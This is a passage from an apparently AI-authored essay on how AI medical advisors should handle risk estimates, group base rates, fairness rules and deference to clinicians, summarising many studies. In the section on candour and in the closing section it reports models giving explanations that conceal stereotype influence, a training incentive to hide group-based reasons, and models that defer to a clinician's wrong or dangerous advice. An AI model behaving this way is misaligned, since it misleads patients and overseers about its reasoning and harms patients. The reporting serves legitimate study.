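Dawid then tries the reverse approach, which starts with a forecast for each individual and tests the forecasts against groups. The forecasts must be calibrated in every subset that someone could pick out using the same information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Over an endless sequence, any two forecasters who pass this test must come to agree. But either of them could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the test can't determine the figure for Sam.

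The result also depends on the information used. Among people to whom one forecaster gives a 40% risk, a better-informed forecaster may give some 10% and others 80%. Both forecasters can be calibrated if the second one's figures average 40% across the group. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but still thinks it reasonable to put limited confidence in a forecaster with a good record. Roth and colleagues take no position on what an individual probability is, and ask only whether people with the same data can agree on one.

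An AI advisor should say what a figure refers to, as in "About 30 in 100 people with these findings have the disease," which someone can check. "Your risk is 30%" sounds more personal but is based on the same evidence.

An advisor can't avoid this limit by listing possible diagnoses instead. A *prediction set* is a list designed to include the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. If the lists include the right diagnosis for 9,000 of the 9,900 people outside the subgroup and for none of the 100 people in it, they still meet a 90% target for the whole population. Roth and colleagues cite methods that extend the guarantee to each of many chosen groups, but extending it to every type of individual is harder. If the data include nobody of exactly one person's type, they can't rule out any diagnosis for that person without further assumptions. A list guaranteed to work whatever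 the truth is would therefore have to include almost every disease.

### When two good forecasts disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about nearly everyone. Suppose model A gives 1,000 younger patients a 10% risk and 1,000 older patients a 30% risk, while model B does the reverse, and 10% of each group are actually ill. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.11, so this score gives no reason to prefer either. Counting the cases in each group shows that A overestimates the risk for older patients and B overestimates it for younger ones. Once these errors are corrected, both models give everyone a 10% risk, and the mean squared error falls to 0.09.

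Roth and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. It takes everyone for whom two forecasts differ by more than some margin and splits them into two groups by which forecast is higher. In the larger group, the average forecasts differ by more than the margin, so the actual rate must be at least half the margin away from one of them. The procedure corrects that forecast and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process must stop, and by then the two forecasts nearly agree for almost everyone.

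The researchers call the data requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But it is still large if the models must agree on nearly everyone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, agreement on all but 1% of people requires 10,000 times as much data as measuring the rate in a single group of that size.

They also consider Kasey, an imaginary person in the remaining 1%. They can't say what Kasey's true risk is, but point out that so few people are in this position that an institution could have a panel of experts review each case or give each person the benefit of the doubt. An AI advisor could likewise refer a patient to a doctor when two good models disagree.

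This safeguard works only if the models disagree. Roth and colleagues say their procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct. If both models give all 10,000 people a 2% risk, there is nothing to reconcile, and neither model will identify the 100 people whose risk is 30%. Language models may well share such errors because they learn from much of the same text.

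### What a language model's confidence is worth

A model whose confidence was lower when it was likely to be wrong could ask for help in those cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found little sign of this pattern in confidence. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of a language model and gave each to 15 chatbots. The chatbots chose one of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment, and rated their own confidence.

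In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), a chatbot said with high confidence that assessment could wait 24–48 hours. The chatbots chose the intended level of urgency only about 53% of the time, but their confidence was high in 95.6% of all ratings. High confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 as evidence of a missed emergency. A doctor who reviewed every answer given with less than high confidence would have checked about 73 answers and caught none of the 23 misses.

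In 20 of the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbot typically recognised that the person was in a bad state but played down the urgency, often because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other classic warning sign. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same case, a person with panic disorder who had eaten and drunk too little for five days, had hardly slept and wasn't safe without supervision.

The 23 errors came from only nine cases, and Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B made 14 of them. Seven chatbots missed no emergencies, but each was tested on only 28, so their true miss rates could be as high as 12%. The models all date from March 2026 or earlier. The messages also contained every relevant fact, whereas real patients often leave some out. Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast their results with a test on general medical cases in which ChatGPT Health underrated 51.6% of emergencies, so miss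 rates evidently depend heavily on the product and the cases.

Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a sensible order but set different thresholds between urgency levels. The researchers fitted a simple relabelling rule to each chatbot, then tested it on new messages about the same cases. This improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies. Recalibration can therefore help with misplaced thresholds, but it can't make a confidence rating that is nearly always "high" useful as a warning.

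### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A numerical probability is more informative than "high", but a model's decisions may not follow from it. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

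Suppose a model gives 20 patients the same 30% risk of a disease. If that number includes everything the model has inferred about their risk, the model should diagnose the disease no more often in the patients who have it than in those who don't, except by chance. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't change the result, because rescaling a number can't add information to it.

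Many of the failures were mild. Knowing the true diagnosis made a model's decisions at most about 23% easier to predict, and sometimes no easier. Models were generally more willing to diagnose a condition when they stated a higher probability for it, and GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant exceptions. Yamin and colleagues reasonably conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour if someone has checked them for the task.

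When the researchers repeated the same question, a model's answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. That is enough to reverse the advice for a patient near a 10% threshold.

The researchers found another inconsistency that matters when an advisor is deciding whether to ask another question. A model's probability of illness before it learns whether a feverish child is lethargic should equal the average of its probabilities after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. The language models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model did. An advisor that breaks it can't reliably work out how much an answer would change its estimate.

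### Replies that suit most people

A reply based on a correct probability can still be unsuitable, because people can understand the same words differently. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that replies suited to typical users can be dangerous for some psychiatric patients. Their example is someone who writes that a cartel is after them and asks what to do. Advice to go to the police or into hiding would be sensible for most people, but it could strengthen a delusion in someone with poorly treated paranoid schizophrenia.

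A chatbot that recognised the delusion would still have to decide what to say. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to the patient, test it against reality or gently change the subject, and the right choice depends on the patient. It may also depend on tone of voice and other signs that text doesn't convey. Garcia and colleagues think that better prompts and further training can reduce the problem but not remove it. They propose approving such chatbots in stages, for particular settings, with the option of withdrawing approval.

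Their concern about unusual users is sound, since an average satisfaction score could hide these patients just as the squared error hid the 100 people. The claim that the problem results from how language models work is less convincing. A model predicts a reply to the whole conversation, so an earlier mention of a diagnosis or hidden cameras can change which reply is most likely.

The argument also depends on the choice of reference class. Garcia and colleagues judge the cartel message by what it would usually mean in the general population, but the relevant group is people who send that message to a chatbot. They don't report how many of those people are in real danger. If most are delusional, advice to go into hiding is wrong for the typical sender too. Without that base rate, a chatbot can still look for a reply that does little harm whether or not the danger is real, such as asking what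 has happened and whether someone the person trusts is nearby.

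## Whether it is fair to use group membership as evidence

A doctor uses group membership as evidence when she thinks a dizzy patient is less likely to be having a stroke because the patient is 35. Hardly anyone objects to this when the group is an age band, but many people do when it is a race or a sex, even if the statistics are just as good.

The argument for using group statistics anyway is that group membership carries information about a person's risk, that ignoring this information leads to worse decisions, and that worse decisions harm the group's own members. If all three claims are true, an advisor that ignores a patient's race or sex out of respect makes that patient worse off.

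### Testing the accuracy argument

Whether group membership is informative depends on what else the advisor knows. Sex helps to predict a person's height, but not once someone has measured it. Similarly, if a disease is more common in one group only because more of its members smoke, group membership doesn't help to predict the disease in patients whose smoking history the advisor knows.

Ignoring information does harm only if the information would have changed what someone did. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same symptoms. A doctor investigates anyone with a risk of at least 10%, which amounts to counting each case found as a gain of 9 units and each needless investigation as a loss of 1. If the groups' risks are 3% and 6%, the doctor investigates nobody, with or without the group information. If they are 3% and 12%, the average is 7.5%, and a doctor who ignores the groups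 still investigates nobody. A doctor who uses the group information investigates the higher-risk group and finds 120 cases, but also does 880 needless investigations. The net gain is 200 units, all of it for the higher-risk group.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the decision-maker uses it correctly. But suppose both groups really have a risk of 7.5%, and the doctor wrongly believes the risks are 3% and 12%. The doctor now investigates 1,000 people to find 75 cases, a loss of 250 units. Given how much language models exaggerate racial differences when they invent patients, an advisor could easily make this mistake.

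Worse decisions do harm the group's own members on average, but the average can hide a conflict within the group. Suppose one group's risk is 8% and the other's is 16%. A doctor who ignores the groups investigates everyone, because the average risk is 12%. A doctor who uses them stops investigating the lower-risk group. This spares 920 healthy people an investigation but misses 80 cases. The group as a whole again gains 200 units, but the 80 people whose illness is missed are worse off.

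### Offering care and withholding it

In these examples, using group membership to offer care does as much good as using it to withhold care. Most people would still find withholding care much harder to accept, and they have reasons beyond discomfort. Patients can decline a test they are offered, but they rarely know what they missed when no test is offered. Without a test, there is also no result to correct the doctor's estimate if it is wrong. And the losses can fall repeatedly on the same people. A young woman's age is evidence against a heart attack, a stroke and many other diseases, so she risks a missed diagnosis again and again.

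It can still be acceptable to withhold a test that would probably do more harm than good. The distinction between offering and withholding care also stops holding when care is scarce. If a hospital has one free scanner, offering it to one patient means withholding it from another.

### The demand for evidence about the individual

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected to relying on bare statistics in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In one of her cases, a cab forces a woman off the road at night. She can't tell which company owned it, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. Red Cab is therefore probably responsible, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay. Thomson argues that this is because the statistic has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness who saw a red cab would provide better evidence, because the cab's colour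 would have helped to cause the testimony.

A weakness of base rates is that they don't depend on what is true of the individual. The rate of stroke among dizzy 35-year-olds is the same whether or not a particular patient is having a stroke, while the patient's eye movements would probably differ. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual evidence also rests on generalisations. Doctors trust the eye examination only because researchers counted how often it was right in other people.

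Schauer's point is correct, but the difference Thomson noticed remains, because an examination can contradict the doctor's expectation about this patient, whereas the patient's age can't. Also, a doctor who orders a scan accuses nobody, while a court that rules against Red Cab holds it responsible for an injury. Thomson's demand is therefore a weak objection to using a base rate to decide whom to examine, but a much stronger one to using it as a reason not to examine someone.

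### Do moral stakes raise the standard of evidence?

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club in Washington when a white woman handed him a coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and so were many of the club's attendants. Even if it was statistically likely that he was an attendant, she seems to have done something wrong by believing it.

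Several philosophers explain such cases by *moral encroachment*, the view that a belief needs more evidence when it is morally risky. Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled, and stresses that mistakes based on a stereotype repeatedly affect the same people. Sarah Moss argues in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception.

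An advisor can agree with much of this without changing any probability. If the woman had thought Franklin was 80% likely to be an attendant, she could still have asked whether he worked there, because insulting a guest is much worse than waiting a minute for a coat. In medicine, that kind of harm belongs in the action threshold. Encroachment also doesn't always count against base rates. When a young woman has chest pain, the riskier belief is that her heart is fine, so that belief needs more evidence.

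Tamar Szabó Gendler uses Franklin's story in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) to argue that avoiding stereotypes reduces accuracy. In a society where race predicts people's jobs, someone who rejects this must either neglect some base rates or work to control the associations they create. Katherine Puddifoot replies, in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017), that stereotypes also make people less accurate, because they distort how people notice and interpret facts about an individual. A doctor who asks fewer questions because of a stereotype may lose more information than the base rate supplies.

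Gendler and Puddifoot could both be right, because the balance between their concerns depends on how well someone keeps the prior separate from the evidence. Writing the two down as separate numbers helps, but a doctor or language model that forms a single overall impression lacks that safeguard.

### Calibration against equal error rates

Another idea of fairness is that an advisor's mistakes should fall equally on different groups. This idea was publicly disputed in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high-risk. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups.

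*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable except in two cases. Suppose a medical risk score is meant to be calibrated in each group, to give ill people the same average score in both groups, and to do the same for healthy people. It can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

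The proof is short. Call a group's base rate p, the average score of its ill members x, and the average score of its healthy members y. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

It follows that y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same x but different base rates can have the same y only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

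Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If V is the share of flagged people who are ill, then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − miss rate)

If a positive result is equally likely to be correct in two groups, and the groups have the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

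To see how each choice would affect patients, suppose a calibrated score gives everyone a risk of either 50% or 5%, and the doctor's threshold is again 10%. In a higher-risk group of 1,000 people, 400 get the 50% score, so 230 people in the group are ill. In a lower-risk group of 1,000, 100 get the 50% score, so 95 people in the group are ill.

| Whom the doctor investigates | Higher-risk group: cases found | Higher-risk group: needless investigations | Lower-risk group: cases found | Lower-risk group: needless investigations |
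|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a 50% score | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Enough extra people in the lower-risk group to equalise miss rates | 200 | 200 | 83 | 670 |
| Whatever mix equalises miss rates and false-positive rates | 135 | 135 | 56 | 159 |

If the doctor follows the score, the miss rate is 13% in the higher-risk group and 47% in the lower-risk group. Equalising the miss rates means investigating randomly chosen people with a 5% score, which leads to 19 needless investigations for each extra case found. Equalising both kinds of error is worse still, and leaves both groups worse off if the threshold is right. The doctor must ignore about a third of the high scores in the higher-risk group, which misses 65 more cases. In the lower-risk group, the doctor finds about 6 more cases but carries out 109 more needless investigations.

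Equal error rates are therefore a poor target for a medical advisor when base rates really differ. Each group's error rates are still worth measuring, because a miss rate of 47% shows which patients most need a better test. A gap in miss rates can also be a reason to check whether doctors have overlooked cases in one group, making its recorded base rate too low.

### Race in kidney formulas

For about two decades, American laboratories used race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. The usual measure is the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

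In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had a higher GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The widely used 2009 formula therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Researchers had suggested that the difference arose because Black people have more muscle, but the evidence for this was weak.

The multiplier could determine whether someone joined the queue for a transplant. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time before dialysis once their GFR is 20 or lower. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 mg/dl, the 2009 formula gives a GFR of 17.4 if he isn't Black and 20.2 if he is, so he could start building up waiting time only if he isn't Black.

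In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race, which gives both men 18.5. It still uses age and sex. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared several formulas with directly measured GFR. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

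| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula's typical error for Black patients is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction. The error grew for everyone else, and the gap between the two groups' errors widened from 3.2 to 7.5.

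Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can get a patient to a kidney specialist or onto the transplant list sooner. It can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose or turn away a healthy would-be kidney donor. Patients who aren't Black now face the opposite errors.

The clearest effect so far is on transplant waiting times. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received an average of two years' credit. The credit moved them up the queue without adding to the supply of kidneys, so other patients must wait longer. This is fair if the old formula had wrongly delayed the patients who received credit, and its overestimates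 of Black patients' kidney function suggest that it often did.

The new formula seems to have changed less elsewhere. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick et al., 2024) found no clear effect on Black patients' referrals or visits to kidney specialists at Stanford's health system. That is only one system, but the result is plausible, because a changed lab result helps patients only if someone acts on it.

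Better evidence about the patient removes much of the conflict. Cystatin C, like creatinine, is a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, but it depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that formulas using both substances, without race, were more accurate than the new creatinine formula, and their errors differed less between groups. The task force recommended wider use of the cystatin C test.

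### Vyas and colleagues against Manski

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) helped start the wider debate with *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a survey of clinical tools that adjust for race. They warned that many of these adjustments could direct care away from Black patients and others who already received less of it. They wanted developers to ask whether good evidence supports an adjustment, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether it would reduce or increase health inequities.

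The economist Charles Manski disagreed in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2022). He concluded that removing race from risk assessments would harm patients of all races. His reasoning resembles Good's theorem. If race improves the prediction, and the doctor uses the prediction to do what is best for each patient, discarding race can only make decisions worse.

Manski's conclusion follows from those assumptions, but the kidney formula didn't fully meet them. The race term left Black patients' estimates too high, so the formula didn't use the information accurately. The transplant cut-off also allocates scarce organs between patients rather than selecting the best treatment for each one, and an individual patient's interests can't settle whether that allocation is fair.

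The questions that Vyas and colleagues ask have problems too. A predictor can be useful before anyone knows why it works, although a known mechanism makes it more likely to hold in new patients. Asking whether an adjustment reduces inequities can also give the wrong answer, because a less accurate formula might narrow a gap by worsening care for the better-off group. Meanwhile, cardiologists have been adding adjustments for sex, with separate troponin cut-offs for women and men. A blanket rule for or against group adjustments would ignore such differences between cases. It makes more sense to ask which decisions each adjustment would change, who would gain or lose, and whether a better test could replace it.

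### The current rule in the United States

American law doesn't ban race, sex or age as inputs to a medical tool. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) forbids discrimination through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

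The federal health department, HHS, defined these tools to include anything, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, from a flowchart to an AI system. According to the National Law Review, HHS considers whether an organisation has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer or reading medical journals, but doesn't prescribe particular remedies.

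A language model that reads "35-year-old woman" in a patient's notes seems to fall under the duty to identify tools. A program that uses postcodes, which can stand in for race, might not, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals but probably not a consumer chatbot from a company without such funding.

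The rule has survived two recent changes. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the same set of regulations. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those provisions, and the rule on decision tools isn't among them. In July 2026, HHS ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

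LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. The rule on decision tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which also follows a disparate-impact model, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act*. So a tool that unintentionally harms one racial group may still break the rule, though how actively HHS would pursue such a case is uncertain. A formula with an explicit race term is different because it openly treats patients differently by race.

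LeadingAge reports that the July change removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. Using race to offer more care, rather than to withhold it, therefore has less explicit support in the regulations than it used to.

Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what inputs a tool uses. A rule from ONC, the federal office for health software, takes effect around the end of 2026 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). It removes a requirement for "model cards", which describe AI decision-support tools (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Hospitals will still have to identify tools that use race or sex, but they may need to press developers for the information.

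### Using a base rate and condemning it

People often use group statistics themselves but condemn others who do. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told participants about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. On average, participants gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor when judging him, and gave the woman 30% when judging her. Some then learned that the man had performed surgery and put his chance at 86%. Others learned that the woman had performed surgery and put hers at 78%. Bayes' rule, applied to the participants' own estimates, gives 88% for the man and 72% for the woman.

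In another experiment, 93% of 199 people said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated someone who had said the man was more likely, giving an average of 2.3 out of 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. In a version with real money, participants shared 4 of their 30 cents with such a person, compared with 10 cents for someone who called the chances equal.

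Cao and colleagues also had 348 people do both tasks. The participants first gave a man who had spoken to air traffic control a 90% chance of being the pilot rather than a flight attendant, and a woman who had done the same a 68% chance. Later, 79% of them said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they disapproved of someone who favoured the man. Even the participants who disapproved most had thought a man more likely than a woman to be the pilot.

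The disapproval depends on the job. People were nearly neutral about someone who made the same judgement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers. Butchers and doctors have similar proportions of men, so Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the status of the job or the strength of norms about equality.

Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models used gender base rates for the pilots but then gave low ratings to the person who used them for the doctors. The median ratings out of 7 were 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, compared with 3 or 4 from people. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time. When the researchers told the models to share imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to the person who favoured the man and 15 cents to the one who called the chances equal, while GPT-4o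 treated them almost alike. Unlike people, the models also gave low ratings to the judgement about butchers, firefighters and construction workers.

The researchers call this hypocrisy, but the models' answers are easier to defend than most people's. The models nearly always assumed that no nurses perform surgery, which makes the base rate irrelevant. On that assumption, someone who still thought the man more likely would be wrong, so the low ratings make sense and the models' mistake was to give probabilities below 100%. When the researchers asked about nurses first, Claude gave 100% every time. Most of the human participants thought that some nurses perform surgery, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

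Cao and colleagues suggest another defence of people who disapprove when someone says that the man is more likely to be the doctor. A sexist and a statistician could both say this, and listeners may think that sexists are more common, in which case their disapproval would also come from a base rate. Vitali and Banaji reply that the same model had just made an equivalent judgement itself. This shows that its outputs are inconsistent, but it doesn't fully answer the defence, because knowing one's own reasons for a judgement doesn't reveal a stranger's.

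### Candour about group-based reasons

These experiments suggest that an AI advisor could lose users' approval by admitting that it used a base rate for their group. Developers train models partly on people's approval. If people like accurate answers but dislike hearing that their race or sex affected those answers, training could favour models that use race or sex without saying so.

Models can give explanations that leave out what influenced them. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested two older models on ambiguous questions about people from different groups. The models' answers often matched stereotypes, but their explanations cited other details and didn't mention the stereotypes.

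Hiding the reason is bad for the patient, who then can't correct it. If an advisor tells the dizzy 35-year-old that strokes are uncommon at that age, the patient may mention a recent neck injury, which could have torn an artery and caused a stroke. If the advisor says only that a stroke is unlikely, the patient has no reason to mention the injury. A doctor who reads the advice also needs to know that it already takes age into account, to avoid counting age twice.

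If listeners condemn group-based judgements because they suspect prejudice, explaining the judgement may help. An advisor could give the rate and its source, say how much it affected the estimate, and name a finding that would outweigh it. But Cao and colleagues found that people still disapproved when the speaker put the difference at just 8 percentage points, so a number may not be enough. Their experiments asked people to judge remarks about strangers' jobs, and patients might react differently to a statistic about themselves, especially if it came with the offer of a test.

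## When an AI advisor should defer to the user or the clinician

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, however good it is. Psychologists now use *broken leg* for any rare fact that a formula omits and that decisively contradicts its prediction.

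Such a fact has an extreme likelihood ratio. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1, and a broken leg is 500 times as likely if the professor stays home as if the professor goes. The odds of going fall to 9 to 500, or about a 2% chance. The formula omits broken legs only because they are too rare for anyone to have counted their effect on cinema visits.

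An AI advisor often can't see the broken leg, but the user or the doctor can. The advisor then has to decide whether to *defer*, which means letting someone else's judgement or report settle a question in place of its own estimate.

### People claim too many exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians find too many exceptions, or "broken legs", to a formula's conclusions. When clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and change it, they made more wrong changes than right ones. A broken leg is a convincing exception because it is easy to verify and everyone knows how it affects a person's mobility. Most of the exceptions clinicians make, such as a feeling that a patient "isn't the type", lack both of these qualities.

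Courts provide better data, because many American judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large American city who often overrode such recommendations. A judge might do so to be stricter or more lenient overall, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

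About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The judges who beat it seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a violent crime.

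The result depends on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but it held up under several methods of estimating this. The two kinds of judges had similar amounts of experience, which suggests that a person's credentials may not help identify good overrides.

### When an override should stand

Deferring to the user or clinician helps when they have relevant information that the advisor lacks and their overrides are right more often than not. The relevant measure is their accuracy when they disagree with the advisor, which can be very different from their overall accuracy. Suppose an advisor is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone would be right about 850. If the doctor overrides the advisor in 50 cases and is right in 30 of them, while the advisor was right in the other 20, deferring to the doctor raises the total to 910.

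Requiring a doctor's override to be right more often than not makes sense only if a missed illness and a needless test do equal harm. If missing an illness does nine times as much harm, an override that adds a test is worthwhile when it is right more than one time in ten, while one that cancels a test must be right more than nine times in ten. An advisor should therefore defer readily to a doctor who wants a test it considered unnecessary, and ask for a reason when a doctor wants to skip one it recommended.

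Records of past overrides are an unreliable guide to whom an AI system should trust, because people override advice for many reasons. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes three imaginary clinicians whom an AI system advises to start a patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug for diabetes and heart failure. The first accepts the advice after considering it. The second agrees with the evidence but doubts his own skill with the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts the advice because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A system that only counted responses would record two in favour and one against, though only the first clinician's response gives much evidence of whether the advice was good. If most doctors in a clinic lacked confidence with the drug, the system would learn to stop recommending it.

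### Doctors with a model to consult

Studies suggest that doctors who use language models often defer to them too little, at least on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Physicians who could consult a model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who couldn't consult it.

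That doesn't mean doctors should simply follow the model in a clinic. The trial gave everyone the same written descriptions, so the physicians lacked the private information that is the first reason to defer to them. A doctor with a real patient can notice things that never get into the notes, such as a limp or a frightened relative.

The benefits are harder to find in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had help from a model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Few treatments failed in either group, so even a useful tool could have prevented only a small number of failures.

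AI advice might help more in rare cases, because few doctors have seen many of them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors recognise rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit. Less experienced doctors may therefore gain the most from deferring to a model and be the least able to tell when they shouldn't defer to it.

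Members of the public don't defer blindly to AI advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a described patient needed care, then consulted the symptom checker Ada and judged again. When they had been wrong and Ada was right, they switched to the correct answer in 63 of 170 cases (37%). When they had been right and Ada was wrong, they kept their answer in 21 of 29 cases (72%). Their reluctance to change their answers protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice.

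### Models that repeat a doctor's mistakes

An AI advisor can also defer too much. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, in 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting, on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first received the case alone, then received it with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

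When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this improvement must be copying. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. The models also repeated bad advice about next steps. Expert reviewers had rated some of those steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 attempts at each case.

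The researchers then had a simulated clinician argue against each model's diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second, which is roughly the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement as evidence that the clinician is right.

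| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

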